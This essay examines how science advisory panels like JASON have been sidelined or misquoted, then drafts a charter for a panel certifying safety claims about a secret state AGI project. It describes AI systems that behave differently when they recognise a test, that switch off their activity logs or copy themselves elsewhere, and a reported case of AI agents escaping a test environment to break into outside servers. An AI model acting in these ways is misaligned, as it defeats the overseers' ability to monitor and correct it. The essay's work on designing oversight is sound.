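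Even if a sponsor can't close a panel, it can stop asking it questions. A partial solution is for the panel to choose its own studies, as JASON did in 2020 when it studied how universities could restart research safely during the COVID-19 pandemic. JASON could do this because the evidence was public. To see secret evidence, members must have a need to know, which normally depends on a sponsor's request. Congress could remove this obstacle by legally requiring the panel to choose one or two studies a year itself, which would make those studies part of a lawful government function. The project's managers would dislike this provision more than any other, because they could no longer keep a weak result from the panel by never asking about it.

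A reasonable objection to protecting a panel so thoroughly is that some of the government's many advisory bodies are useless, and an agency should be able to drop one that gives bad advice. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, told Defense News in 2019 that it was worth finding out who had used JASON and whether its work had been useful before deciding that the government needed it. Someone other than the sponsor should make that judgement. The Government Accountability Office could review the panel every five years, with access to its classified reports and a record of what officials did with each one, and Congress could then decide whether to renew it.

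## When officials withhold or misstate the findings

Even when a panel has secure funding, officials may withhold its findings from the public or describe them in terms the authors would dispute. The authors must then decide whether to speak out.

An adviser who discusses private but unclassified advice may never be invited back, while one who reveals classified facts may lose their clearance and go to prison. The advisers who have corrected officials most successfully could make their case without secret evidence, which a panel reviewing a state AGI project would often need.

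### Advising or legitimising

In *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Primack and von Hippel (1974) examined several American controversies over technology, including missile defence, pesticides and a supersonic airliner. They found that officials in every case had ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. Frank von Hippel is the physicist who later worked out what the 1990 panel on nuclear weapon safety had left out.

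They object that private advisers lend officials credibility without informing citizens. An official who announces that eminent scientists have reviewed a programme gives the public a reason to trust it but no facts to judge it by. In the chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma*, Primack and von Hippel write that an adviser must therefore work out whether officials want advice or want someone to "legitimize" a decision. But an adviser who refuses to take part deprives the government of good advice.

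Insiders reply that access gives them influence, and that they would lose that access if they talked. In *Mr. President, What About...?*, a report on a meeting of past and present presidential advisers, Mervis writes that their advice must stay confidential to be useful. An adviser who goes public may also be replaced by someone more obedient.

Primack and von Hippel accept that advisers can lose influence by speaking out, but think they overestimate how much they save by staying quiet. Advisers know how hard the current fight is but have not yet met the difficulties of future ones, so those look easier to win. Primack and von Hippel also reject the idea that an adviser owes an agency the loyalty a lawyer owes a client. A lawyer's client faces an opponent who also has a lawyer, whereas the agency's "opponents" are Congress and the public, who may have no experts of their own. They propose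 that advisers have a duty to speak out when a policy may threaten public health or welfare, or when officials impede public debate by suppressing or misrepresenting information.

### JASON and Vietnam

Both sides can cite JASON's work on the Vietnam War. In a secret report in August 1966, its scientists concluded that bombing North Vietnam was not working. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara attached their conclusions to a memorandum urging President Johnson not to bomb more heavily. Johnson was unconvinced. JASON repeated the study in December 1967 and reached the same conclusion, but the bombing continued.

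The scientists had also endorsed an alternative to bombing, a barrier of electronic sensors to detect soldiers and supplies moving into South Vietnam. The military built part of it but kept bombing. One leader of the summer study later resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel. "Whatever advice you give the military will be twisted."

The Nautilus Institute says the bombing and barrier studies had a major effect on McNamara's view that the United States could not win. But the president had the final say, and Congress and the public could not use a report they had never seen. They learned of it in 1971 from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official then working with the RAND Corporation, had copied the history and given it to newspapers.

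JASON remained unpopular after the disclosure. Antiwar scientists had already objected to the group, and an appeal preserved by Science for the People accused some leading scientists of serving "a military adventure that most of us regard as criminal". Members at Columbia University received hate mail and threatening telephone calls. In the summer of 1972 student demonstrators in Europe stopped two prominent physicists from lecturing and forced a summer school to close early. The public now knew about the barrier as well as JASON's arguments against the bombing. Primack and von Hippel concede that openness would not necessarily have protected these advisers, but they argue that scientists who help make public decisions should answer for them anyway.

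The nuclear report of 1967 stayed secret much longer. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) assumed that the war would not spread beyond the region. It first considered what targets there were and how much nuclear weapons would help if only the United States used them, and then what would happen if the Soviet Union or China gave the other side nuclear weapons to use in reply. American weapons would do little against a scattered enemy, but American troops were concentrated in large bases, and in the worst case a nuclear reply would leave their fighting capability "essentially annihilated". The report concluded that the political effects of using the weapons first would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic" (quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*).

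The best evidence for the insiders' case is Seymour Deitchman's recollection that talk of using the weapons stopped after this report, but it is one man's memory. The report's summary, which the institute also published in *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, begins by noting that military experts and the public already widely agreed that the weapons would not be worth using, so the talk might have stopped without JASON.

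Secrecy also hid a weakness in the report. Steven Weinberg, one of its authors, later admitted that they had largely expected their conclusions, and that he would not have helped if he had expected different ones. His reasons were ethical, and the report omitted them. The military analysis may still be right, but critics who might have tested it could not read it for 35 years.

The Pentagon declassified the report in 2002, after taking 19 years to answer the Nautilus Institute's freedom-of-information request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Kucia's *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* records that the institute published it in March 2003. By then the war had been over for almost 28 years. The report was still useful to people arguing about the Bush administration's plans for nuclear weapons, but it came too late to help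 anyone decide whether to support the war.

A more recent JASON report took less time to emerge. In 2018 the State Department asked the group about strange sounds that staff at the US embassy in Havana had recorded, which some people attributed to a weapon. JASON concluded that the most likely source was a cricket, though this did not explain why the staff felt ill. The public saw the report only in 2021, after BuzzFeed News requested it. Two biologists had reached the same conclusion about the sounds in January 2019 by analysing a recording that the Associated Press had published. Their work suggests that releasing raw evidence can be at least as useful as releasing a panel's verdict, because outsiders can then check the evidence themselves.

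### The supersonic transport

President Kennedy committed the government in 1963 to helping industry build a supersonic airliner. By 1969 the design weighed more than twice as much as planned and made a louder sonic boom. President Nixon commissioned two reviews, one by senior officials and one by outside experts under the physicist and JASON member Richard Garwin. Garwin's panel recommended ending the development contracts and withdrawing government support. In September Nixon announced that the project would go ahead, and the White House kept the panel's report private.

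Officials then misdescribed the report. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, had set up Garwin's panel and had advised against subsidising the aircraft. Yet in April 1970, according to the notes to *Advice and Dissent*, he wrote to Representative Henry Reuss that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical". When another congressman pressed him, DuBridge said he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

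Because DuBridge had mentioned the report publicly, several congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. Garwin opposed the project without releasing the report. He showed how the government had relaxed the contract's requirements each time Boeing failed to meet them. In his most quoted comparison, he said one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

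Anyone could check that figure. The supersonic design produced 125 decibels on the scale used for aircraft noise, and the limit for new jumbo jets was 108. Decibels are logarithmic, so N identical aircraft together are 10 × log₁₀ N decibels louder than one. The 17-decibel gap therefore corresponds to 10^1.7, or about 50, aircraft.

In mid-1970 the House approved money for the project by only 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected it that December by 52 to 41, and Congress ended the project the following March. Garwin's testimony was one of many things that helped end it. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the same book, describes William Shurcliff as perhaps the most effective scientist in the campaign. Shurcliff, a physicist, used only public information and worked in his spare time. He ran a group of about 4,000 members from home and sent out maps of the areas where people would hear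 sonic booms.

Publishing documents was not enough to change votes. Reuss had obtained the senior officials' unfavourable review in 1969, but Congress still funded the aircraft that year by almost the usual margin. Members began to change their votes once campaigners had explained the facts and an election was approaching.

Two environmentalists had meanwhile sued for Garwin's report. The government argued that the report belonged to the president, so the Freedom of Information Act did not apply. In April 1971 an appeals court disagreed. Chief Judge Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, reasoned that DuBridge's office evaluated federal programmes as well as advising the president, so it was an agency and the report was an agency record. The law protected private deliberation, but it protected facts only if they were "inextricably intertwined" with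 the making of policy.

Judge Wilkey agreed with the result but made a good case for private advice, arguing that officials would get less honest opinions if their subordinates feared publication. Bazelon's distinction between facts and advice partly answers that concern, because a panel could advise an official privately and still publish its findings.

The court sent the case back for a lower court to consider the law's exemptions, rather than ordering the report's release. The government released the report that August, which made the lawsuit moot, according to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). Congress had killed the project five months earlier. The ruling would be much less help in getting a report on a state AGI project released, because the act exempts properly classified information. Bazelon noted that if the government claimed a risk to national defence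 and described the document well enough, a judge would not need to read it.

### When officials misquote an adviser

A dispute over missile defence at about the same time shows how quickly a named adviser can correct the record. In March 1969 the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, defended a new system called Safeguard before a Senate subcommittee. When senators asked which independent scientists he had consulted, Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist. Two days later Panofsky told the subcommittee that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained why he thought building Safeguard was unwise.

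In 1970 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators that a committee of scientists, including opponents of Safeguard, had reported that the equipment would "do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Senators asked for the report, but the Pentagon refused to provide it because it was confidential. Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, who had helped write the report, told the subcommittee's chairman in writing that they had not endorsed Safeguard. Both then testified, and less than a month later, on 24 July, the Pentagon released the report. It concluded that a different system could protect American missiles more cheaply, and it recorded no agreement on whether Safeguard would protect the population from a Chinese attack.

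Contradicting the Pentagon in public did not end Drell's career as an adviser, since he and Foster served together on the 1990 panel on nuclear weapon safety. Garwin also went on advising the government for decades. Insiders are right that advisers who speak out can lose access, but in this case the President's Science Advisory Committee, to which several of these dissenters belonged, suffered more than they did. Nixon abolished it in 1973, and its members' public opposition to his programmes was probably one reason.

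These corrections worked because officials had cited particular people and a Senate subcommittee wanted to hear from them. Primack and von Hippel also point out that the scientists could discuss what Safeguard would do without revealing its classified details. In the cases Primack and von Hippel studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when officials had named and misquoted them. That is a problem for a group like JASON, whose members are mostly anonymous. If an official misstates its findings, the chair may be the only person who can object, and the chair also has to keep the sponsor happy.

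Officials can also mislead without saying anything false. When McNamara announced a limited missile defence in 1967, he cited seven leading scientists who had advised against a larger one. He did not mention that six of them had opposed the limited system too. Advisers can correct this kind of omission in one sentence, but only if they are free to disclose the rest of their advice.

### How much influence access buys

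Primack and von Hippel concluded that publicly available information, and what scientists did with it, influenced the outcome of each controversy much more than private advice. But they chose issues that had become national debates. If private advice quietly stops a bad idea, there is no debate to study, so their sample was bound to make insiders look less effective than they are.

Their own book contains evidence that supports the insiders. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy refused to deploy a missile defence after their scientific advisers told them the technology was inadequate. The scientists won their battles with the military for nearly a decade, and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* that the battles in those years took place entirely in secret.

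The best example in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, another chapter, is about pesticides. In 1962 Garwin read Rachel Carson's articles on the damage done by DDT, handed out copies at a meeting of the President's Science Advisory Committee and urged the committee to investigate. The resulting panel heard from the Agriculture Department, the chemical industry and Carson herself. It recommended that the government work towards eliminating pesticides that last for years in the environment. Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and said he had already told the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations.

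Even this success depended on a public book, since the panel would probably not have existed without Carson's. The panel's access to officials did not always help, either. While it was working, its members objected strongly to a plan to spray Norfolk, Virginia, with a chemical more toxic than DDT, but the Agriculture Department sprayed the city on schedule. Campaigners needed another decade to curtail the commercial misuse of long-lasting pesticides.

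In these cases, private advice worked best when the recipient had not yet committed to a policy. Kennedy wanted an independent view of pesticides. Johnson was under heavy political pressure to build a missile defence, and Nixon wanted the airliner. The leaders of a state AGI project would probably resemble Johnson and Nixon, because they would have spent enormous sums and would fear losing to a rival. Advisers should still try to persuade them, since a private warning might prevent an accident.

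However, the insiders' argument that they are more useful if they stay silent applies only to private advice, not to scientists who have agreed to certify a claim for the public. If officials withhold the certificate, the public learns nothing, and if they then announce that independent experts reviewed the system, the public is worse off than if the panel had never met.

### A law that made the reports public

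Congress has sometimes removed this choice from officials. In 1956 a company wanted to build the Fermi reactor, an experimental nuclear power plant on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's reactor safety committee advised that there was too little information to be sure the plant could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld the committee's report and approved construction that August.

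Members of Congress learned of the committee's doubts because one of the commissioners had mentioned them at a hearing. In 1957 Congress made the committee, now called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, permanent by law. The law required the committee to review each application for a power reactor and the commission to publish the committee's report, except for any classified part. The commission could still overrule the committee, but no longer without the public knowing.

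The Fermi plant suffered a partial meltdown in October 1966, when a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. Nobody was hurt. The accident suggests that the committee's doubts were reasonable and that people living nearby had an interest in hearing them, though it does not prove that the commission should have refused permission ten years earlier.

According to *Toward an Open Advisory System*, another chapter by Primack and von Hippel, the commission still closed the parts of the committee's meetings that dealt with the safety systems of particular reactors, citing trade secrets. It opened some sessions after a lawyer working for the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader threatened to sue.

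The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires agencies to announce advisory committees' meetings and make their papers available, subject to the exemptions in the freedom-of-information law. Primack and von Hippel warned that the act could be read as covering only committees whose members officials appoint directly. That reading would exclude JASON, which chooses its own members.

The exception for classified material matters more. Most information about a commercial reactor is unclassified, so the 1957 law made a real difference. A state AGI project might classify nearly every page of a safety report. A law modelled on the 1957 act would then give the public almost nothing to read, unless it also required an unclassified version.

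### When the finding is classified

An adviser who believes officials have classified a finding improperly can challenge the decision from inside the government. President Obama's order on classification encourages anyone with authorised access to make such challenges in good faith. It bars agencies from retaliating and allows an appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments. But everyone on the panel works for the executive branch. When Nixon set up a similar committee in 1972, a congressman called his order "a document written by classifiers for classifiers". Primack and von Hippel wanted Congress to create an independent board instead.

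A challenge may still be worth making, because much of what officials withhold might do little harm if published. In 1970 a task force of the Pentagon's own Defense Science Board estimated that the department could reduce its classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90%. But appeals take time, and if the project has already replaced the AI system in question, a successful appeal would be mainly of historical interest.

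Congress is usually a better audience because a committee can hear classified evidence in closed session, question the officials responsible, and refuse them money. It can also invite an adviser by name, as Senate committees invited Garwin and Drell, so the adviser does not have to volunteer. But members who hear a secret finding must generally keep it secret, so this route can change what the government does without the public learning why.

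A panel member can also resign. A resignation alerts outsiders that something may be wrong, but without an explanation they cannot tell whether the cause was a dangerous AI system or a dispute over money. The panel also loses someone who understood the problem.

The remaining option is to leak the findings. Primack and von Hippel defend leaks of information that the public has a right to know, but they found that leaks often achieve little. In March 1969 the *New York Times* accurately reported the officials' negative views of the supersonic airliner, but few people took much interest until the documents came out seven months later. A report without an author to explain it is easy to dismiss, and the author of a classified report could not come forward without risking prosecution. A leak from an AGI project could also help someone defeat a safeguard.

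### The insiders a panel depends on

A panel can only certify what it has seen, and it often learns what to ask for from people who work on the project. Employees know which tests the team abandoned and which results worried them. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews with staff. Employees who help a panel face greater risks than the reviewers, because their employer can fire them.

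A dispute at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shows how this can go wrong even when nothing is classified. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and added that its work required "a high degree of trust".

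Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

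Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the researchers shared or which rules it thinks they broke. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might break a real rule while trying to help an evaluator, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against someone whose help had embarrassed it. There was the same uncertainty about why the government withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance.

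Whatever OpenAI's motive, an employee who saw this happen would have reason to be careful with the next evaluator. They might answer questions but volunteer nothing. The evaluator would probably not notice, because notes from a cautious interview look much like notes from a candid one with little to report.

The danger would be greater in a state AGI project. Suppose the panel is checking the monitor's 95% catch rate, and an engineer knows of a separate experiment in which the AI system copied itself to another computer. The engineer might break the need-to-know rule by mentioning it, and risk punishment beyond losing their job. The panel would not know to ask for permission to discuss an experiment it had never heard of.

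## A worked charter for a panel reviewing a state AGI project

Suppose Congress funds a secret AGI project in 2027 and the Defense Department runs it. The public knows the project exists, but its systems and test results are classified. The project trains a new version of its main system about every four months, and federal staff use the current version for office work about a million times a day. Congress sets up a panel of 40 cleared scientists to certify the project's claims about the system's safety. The panel's charter has seven clauses.

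### The charter

> **Clause 1 (Client)** The panel works for the Armed Services Committees of the House and Senate. The chair or the senior minority member of either committee may request a review. The panel also conducts two reviews of its own choosing each year.

The three physicists who reviewed nuclear weapon safety in 1990 could criticise two departments bluntly because they worked for a House committee. But one party may control the White House and both committees and prefer not to ask awkward questions, so the charter gives the minority a right to put questions to the panel. Because a minority could abuse that right to embarrass the president, the panel needs to be free to turn down any question that isn't technical. Another drawback of working for Congress is that the project's director will be more guarded with reviewers who report to a committee than with advisers who report only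 to the director.

> Clause 2 sets out the panel's legal basis. An act of Congress creates the panel for ten years, declares its reviews a lawful government function, and provides funding that stays available for three years. The Library of Congress holds the contract with the panel's non-profit host.

Congress made the reactor safety committee permanent by law in 1957, and the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer suppress the committee's reports. The 2019 law on JASON is the example to avoid, because it required the Pentagon to keep using the group without guaranteeing any money. The words "lawful government function" help the panel meet the need-to-know rule, though officials would still decide who sees what.

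A panel inside the legislative branch would avoid a problem that an independent federal commission might face. The Federation of American Scientists, in its proposal for an AI evaluation clearinghouse, expects recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. A legislative panel couldn't order the project to do anything, but it wouldn't need that power if its job were only to certify. Getting the law passed would be the harder part, since a president who wanted the project to move fast might veto it.

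> Clause 3, selection. The National Academies choose the first ten members, who choose the other 30. Members then choose their successors, and nobody serves more than six years. Members may not own shares in an AI developer, and may not have worked for one, or for the project, in the past two years. The panel publishes its members' names, their other ties and its criteria for choosing them.

Under this charter, the panel chooses its own members, as JASON does, and names them publicly, as the Academies do. The charter also requires published criteria for membership. This idea comes from Liu's plan for Executive Order 14409, in which the Federation of American Scientists asked NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models. If the criteria were secret, outsiders could not judge whether a partner or a panel member met them.

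In the invented example from the discussion of clearances, only about 20 willing, independent citizens could audit a leading AI system, so perhaps half of the panel's 40 members would have to be statisticians, computer security engineers and scientists from other fields. The two-year rule will also exclude some of the best candidates. Foreign intelligence services can use a published list of names to choose whom to target.

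> **Clause 4. Access.** Reviewers may run the exact version of the system in use, with and without its safeguards, inside the project's buildings. They may run tests without warning, interview staff alone and see all test records, including those of abandoned tests. Staff do not need permission to tell reviewers about any experiment on the system. Reviewers may not take a copy of the model away.

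Four AI companies have already let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. The charter's sentence about staff is meant for an engineer who knows of a worrying experiment the panel has never heard of. For staff inside a government project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests going further with a formal dissent channel, in which a surrogate argues the objector's case so that the objector stays anonymous. The charter could let that surrogate bring a case to the panel. Under the charter, the project would accept 40 more people who could leak something, and interruptions to its work whenever reviewers need the machines.

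> **Clause 5 (classification review)** Officials have 30 days to review a draft certificate. They must mark every cut and give the panel a reason for it. The panel may state publicly whether the cuts affect its conclusion.

METR negotiated a similar right at Anthropic, and the Pentagon already has to publish its inspector general's reports within 60 days. A short deadline could lead to unnecessary cuts, because a reviewer short of time will find it safer to cut a doubtful paragraph than to work out whether it is harmless. The charter therefore asks for a reason for each cut.

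> Clause 6, dissent. Every certificate gives the number of reviewers for and against. Any reviewer may attach up to 300 words of dissent, which go through the same classification review on the same deadline.

JASON's history has no good precedent for publishing dissent, and its 2009 summary on ageing warheads didn't say whether members agreed. Officials who dislike a finding will quote the dissent and ignore the majority, but readers are still better off seeing both.

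> **Clause 7 (Refusal)** If officials refuse to release a certificate or miss the deadline, the panel sends its full classified report to both committees the next day. It also publishes a notice, using wording that officials approved when the charter took effect. The panel may publicly disown any official statement that cites the unreleased work.

The notice for clause 7 might read: "The panel finished review 5 on 24 July. Officials have not released the certificate. The panel endorses no public statement about its findings." Officials should approve this wording before there is any finding to hide, because they would be reluctant to do so afterwards. Garwin's panel on the supersonic airliner had no such notice in 1969, and the White House could describe its report almost as it liked. A rival could still learn something from the notice. If officials withheld only bad news, a rival could infer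 from every refusal that there was a problem, but not what it was.

### Budget

JASON's members earned $850 a day in 2004, which would come to $1.02 million for 40 members working 30 days each. Under the charter, the daily rate is $1,200, which is less than the 2004 rate after inflation and comes to $1.44 million for the same amount of work. The other figures below are rough assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
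|---|---|---|
| Members' fees | 40 people × 30 days × $1,200 | $1.44 million |
| Permanent testing staff | 12 people × $300,000, including benefits | $3.60 million |
| Host, meetings and secure space | What the House added for JASON's overheads in 2020 | $3.00 million |
| Routine tests | 4 reviews × 3 claims × 3,000 trials × $20 | $0.72 million |
| One search for a very rare failure | 300,000 trials × $20 | $6.00 million |
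| Total | | $14.76 million |

Clearing all 52 people would add about $260,000 in the first year, and a one-time reserve to cover eight months of all costs except computing would add another $5.4 million. The yearly total is well above the $9 million or so that agencies have been committing to JASON, and members' fees make up only about a tenth of that total. The $20 cost per trial is the least certain figure. If the trials were long tasks costing $200 each, computing alone would cost $67 million.

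### A calendar that follows the models

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams in a government project report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in "effective compute", and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on a given list. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. When the paper came out in 2025, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

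If the project's effective compute grew tenfold in a year, a rule based on doublings would trigger three reviews (log₂ 10 is about 3.3), while either of the looser rules would trigger one. The panel uses doublings and allows a fourth review when the project gives the system new permissions.

Members meet in the summer for 20 of their 30 days to design the next year's tests. The remaining ten days per member total 400 working days across the panel, enough for nine members to spend 11 days on each of four reviews. Some of those reviews will fall in the middle of a university term, so the panel needs many more members than any one review uses.

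For each review, the permanent staff get the new version on the same day as the project's own testers. The staff run the standard tests for two weeks, then nine members examine the results, and the draft goes to officials on day 30. If officials take their full 30 days, the certificate comes out on day 60, halfway through the version's four-month life.

With a standard form, officials could approve the wording once and afterwards check only the numbers and anything new, perhaps in five days. Urgent dangers need a faster route. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. The project could include the panel's chair among the recipients of a similar alert.

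### A sample certificate

Suppose the project has retrained its system and now claims that it no longer tries to switch off its activity logs. The panel publishes this invented certificate:

> Panel staff tested version 4.1 of the system from 1 to 14 July 2028 to see whether it tries to switch off its activity logs during office work. They ran 3,000 trials, each on a different task drawn at random from June's real requests, and saw no attempt. They ran no other trials of this question on this version. If later requests resemble June's, and the system behaves in use as it does in tests, the panel is 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses leads to an attempt. That still allows up to 1,000 attempts per million uses. In 210 trials the system wrote that it might be in a test. The panel cannot tell how often it treated the task as a possible test without writing so. Seven of nine reviewers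 support this certificate. The other two object that June's requests included almost no long tasks, and their statement follows. Officials removed one sentence, about how the logs work, which does not affect the conclusion. This certificate covers version 4.1 only and lapses on 31 October 2028, or sooner if the project changes the system's permissions.

Readers can check the central number. If the system makes an attempt in a fraction p of uses, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3/n.

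| Trials with no attempt | 95% upper bound | Attempts per million uses still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

At a million uses a day, a clean result from 3,000 trials is compatible with 1,000 attempts a day. The true number may be zero, but the panel can't establish that from these trials. To lower the bound to one attempt a day, the panel would need three million clean trials, which would cost $60 million.

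If officials remove the number of trials from the certificate, readers learn only that staff saw no attempt, and they can't tell which row of the table applies. The statement that there were no other trials matters too, because without it the project could run several batches and report only a clean one. If the system makes an attempt in 1% of uses and the project runs ten separate batches of 300 trials, the chance that at least one batch is clean is about 40%. A rival would learn little about what the system can do from the number of trials or from the statement that there were no others. It might learn more from the volume of use, so the certificate gives a rate per million uses and omits the total.

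The bound applies only to tasks like the ones in the trials. The two dissenters worry about long tasks. If long tasks made up 5% of later work and the system tried to switch off the logs in a tenth of them, there would be 5,000 attempts per million uses, five times the certificate's limit. Repeating tasks can also weaken the evidence. If staff had run 30 tasks 100 times each and the system had done much the same thing every time, the 3,000 trials would have provided little more evidence than 30.

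A system that recognises tests can invalidate the calculation. Suppose it makes an attempt in 1% of real uses but recognises 99% of tests and makes none in those. Only about 30 of the 3,000 trials then measure its ordinary behaviour, and the chance that all 30 are clean is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The panel would probably report no attempts while federal staff faced 10,000 per million uses. Excluding the 210 trials in which the system mentioned a test raises the bound only slightly, to about 1 in 930, and leaves in any trials where it recognised the test without mentioning it. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help either. The panel would do better to look for gaps in the logs of real use, using a separate computer that the system can't reach.

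The panel never certifies the system as safe. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that testers can learn a great deal about a powerful model but still can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. The article treats this as a reason to license private testers and build up the science, but it is also a reason for a panel to certify narrow claims.

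### Signs that the panel has become a formality

A panel can keep all seven clauses and still stop mattering. Congress should worry if it notices any of these:

- Most certificates come out after the project has replaced the version they describe.
- In two years, no certificate has been weaker than the project's own claim.
- The panel has stopped using its right to choose two reviews a year, or the project drafts the questions that the committees send.
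- Reviewers watch demonstrations but have not run a surprise test for months.
- Nobody ever dissents.
- Officials mention that a panel of eminent scientists reviews the project, and never quote a certificate.
- Members take jobs at the project soon after favourable reviews.

None of these proves much alone, since a careful project might deserve two years of good results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) could check the reviewers more directly by planting ten faults in the test records and counting how many they find. It would have to reveal the faults before the panel published anything. If the reviewers found only two, their certificates would deserve little trust.

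Congress can also accidentally create a review that is only a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would have to evaluate models before release. The center could not block a model, and developers could release one anyway if the center missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as the center's capacity to carry it out. Under the invented charter, the project can also go ahead without a certificate, but the public would at least see that it had none.

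### Congress and its auditors

Congress could investigate the project directly instead of relying on a panel, and it has powers that no group of scientists has. But few committee staff could design an evaluation that a capable AI system wouldn't recognize as a test, and members at a closed hearing mostly hear what the witnesses have prepared.

GAO has permanent auditors and regularly publishes its findings. It would be good at checking whether the project followed its own rules, kept its records and answered the panel's recommendations. To test the system, GAO would have to recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the panel, probably for full-time jobs, and many professors would not give up their laboratories to take one. The charter therefore leaves the testing to the panel and has GAO audit the panel. GAO's role as auditor is also why the Library of Congress holds the contract.

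### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ over who would check the models.

The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed private bodies called independent verification organizations. Under the July version, described in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire one of these verifiers and let it see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. Large developers would also have to undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety rules and publish the report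 with redactions.

That provides outside review and a public report, which is more scrutiny than a state AGI project would otherwise face. But the public report is the compliance audit, and the summary mentions neither a duty to publish the verifier's deeper assessment nor security clearances. The verifier would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A panel like JASON should refuse that question because it isn't purely technical.

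The July version would probably not cover a state project anyway. It defines the largest developers partly by gross revenues above $5 billion, and a government agency has no revenues in the ordinary sense. A contractor might meet the test, but the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful federal activity". GAO would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry, but the worry about a state project is whether they are independent of the government. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licensed the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the president appoints the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

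Trahan released a revised version in November. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act also relies on verification organizations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A state project might never release its system to the public, so a rule tied to release could leave it unreviewed for years. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies who would evaluate and report risks.

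The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external use. This comes closest to the access in clause 4, and government employees can hold clearances. Representative Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican backer, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it "brings in an outside set of eyes", but government evaluators would not be outsiders at a state project.

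The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act doesn't mention cleared scientists from outside government or unclassified summaries of secret findings, and neither does the comparison of the three bills by Hashim and colleagues. Judging by these descriptions, Congress would have to add both and state explicitly that the law covers the government's own projects. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. That is long enough for the scientists to get security clearances, but the invented project would train four more versions of its system in that time.
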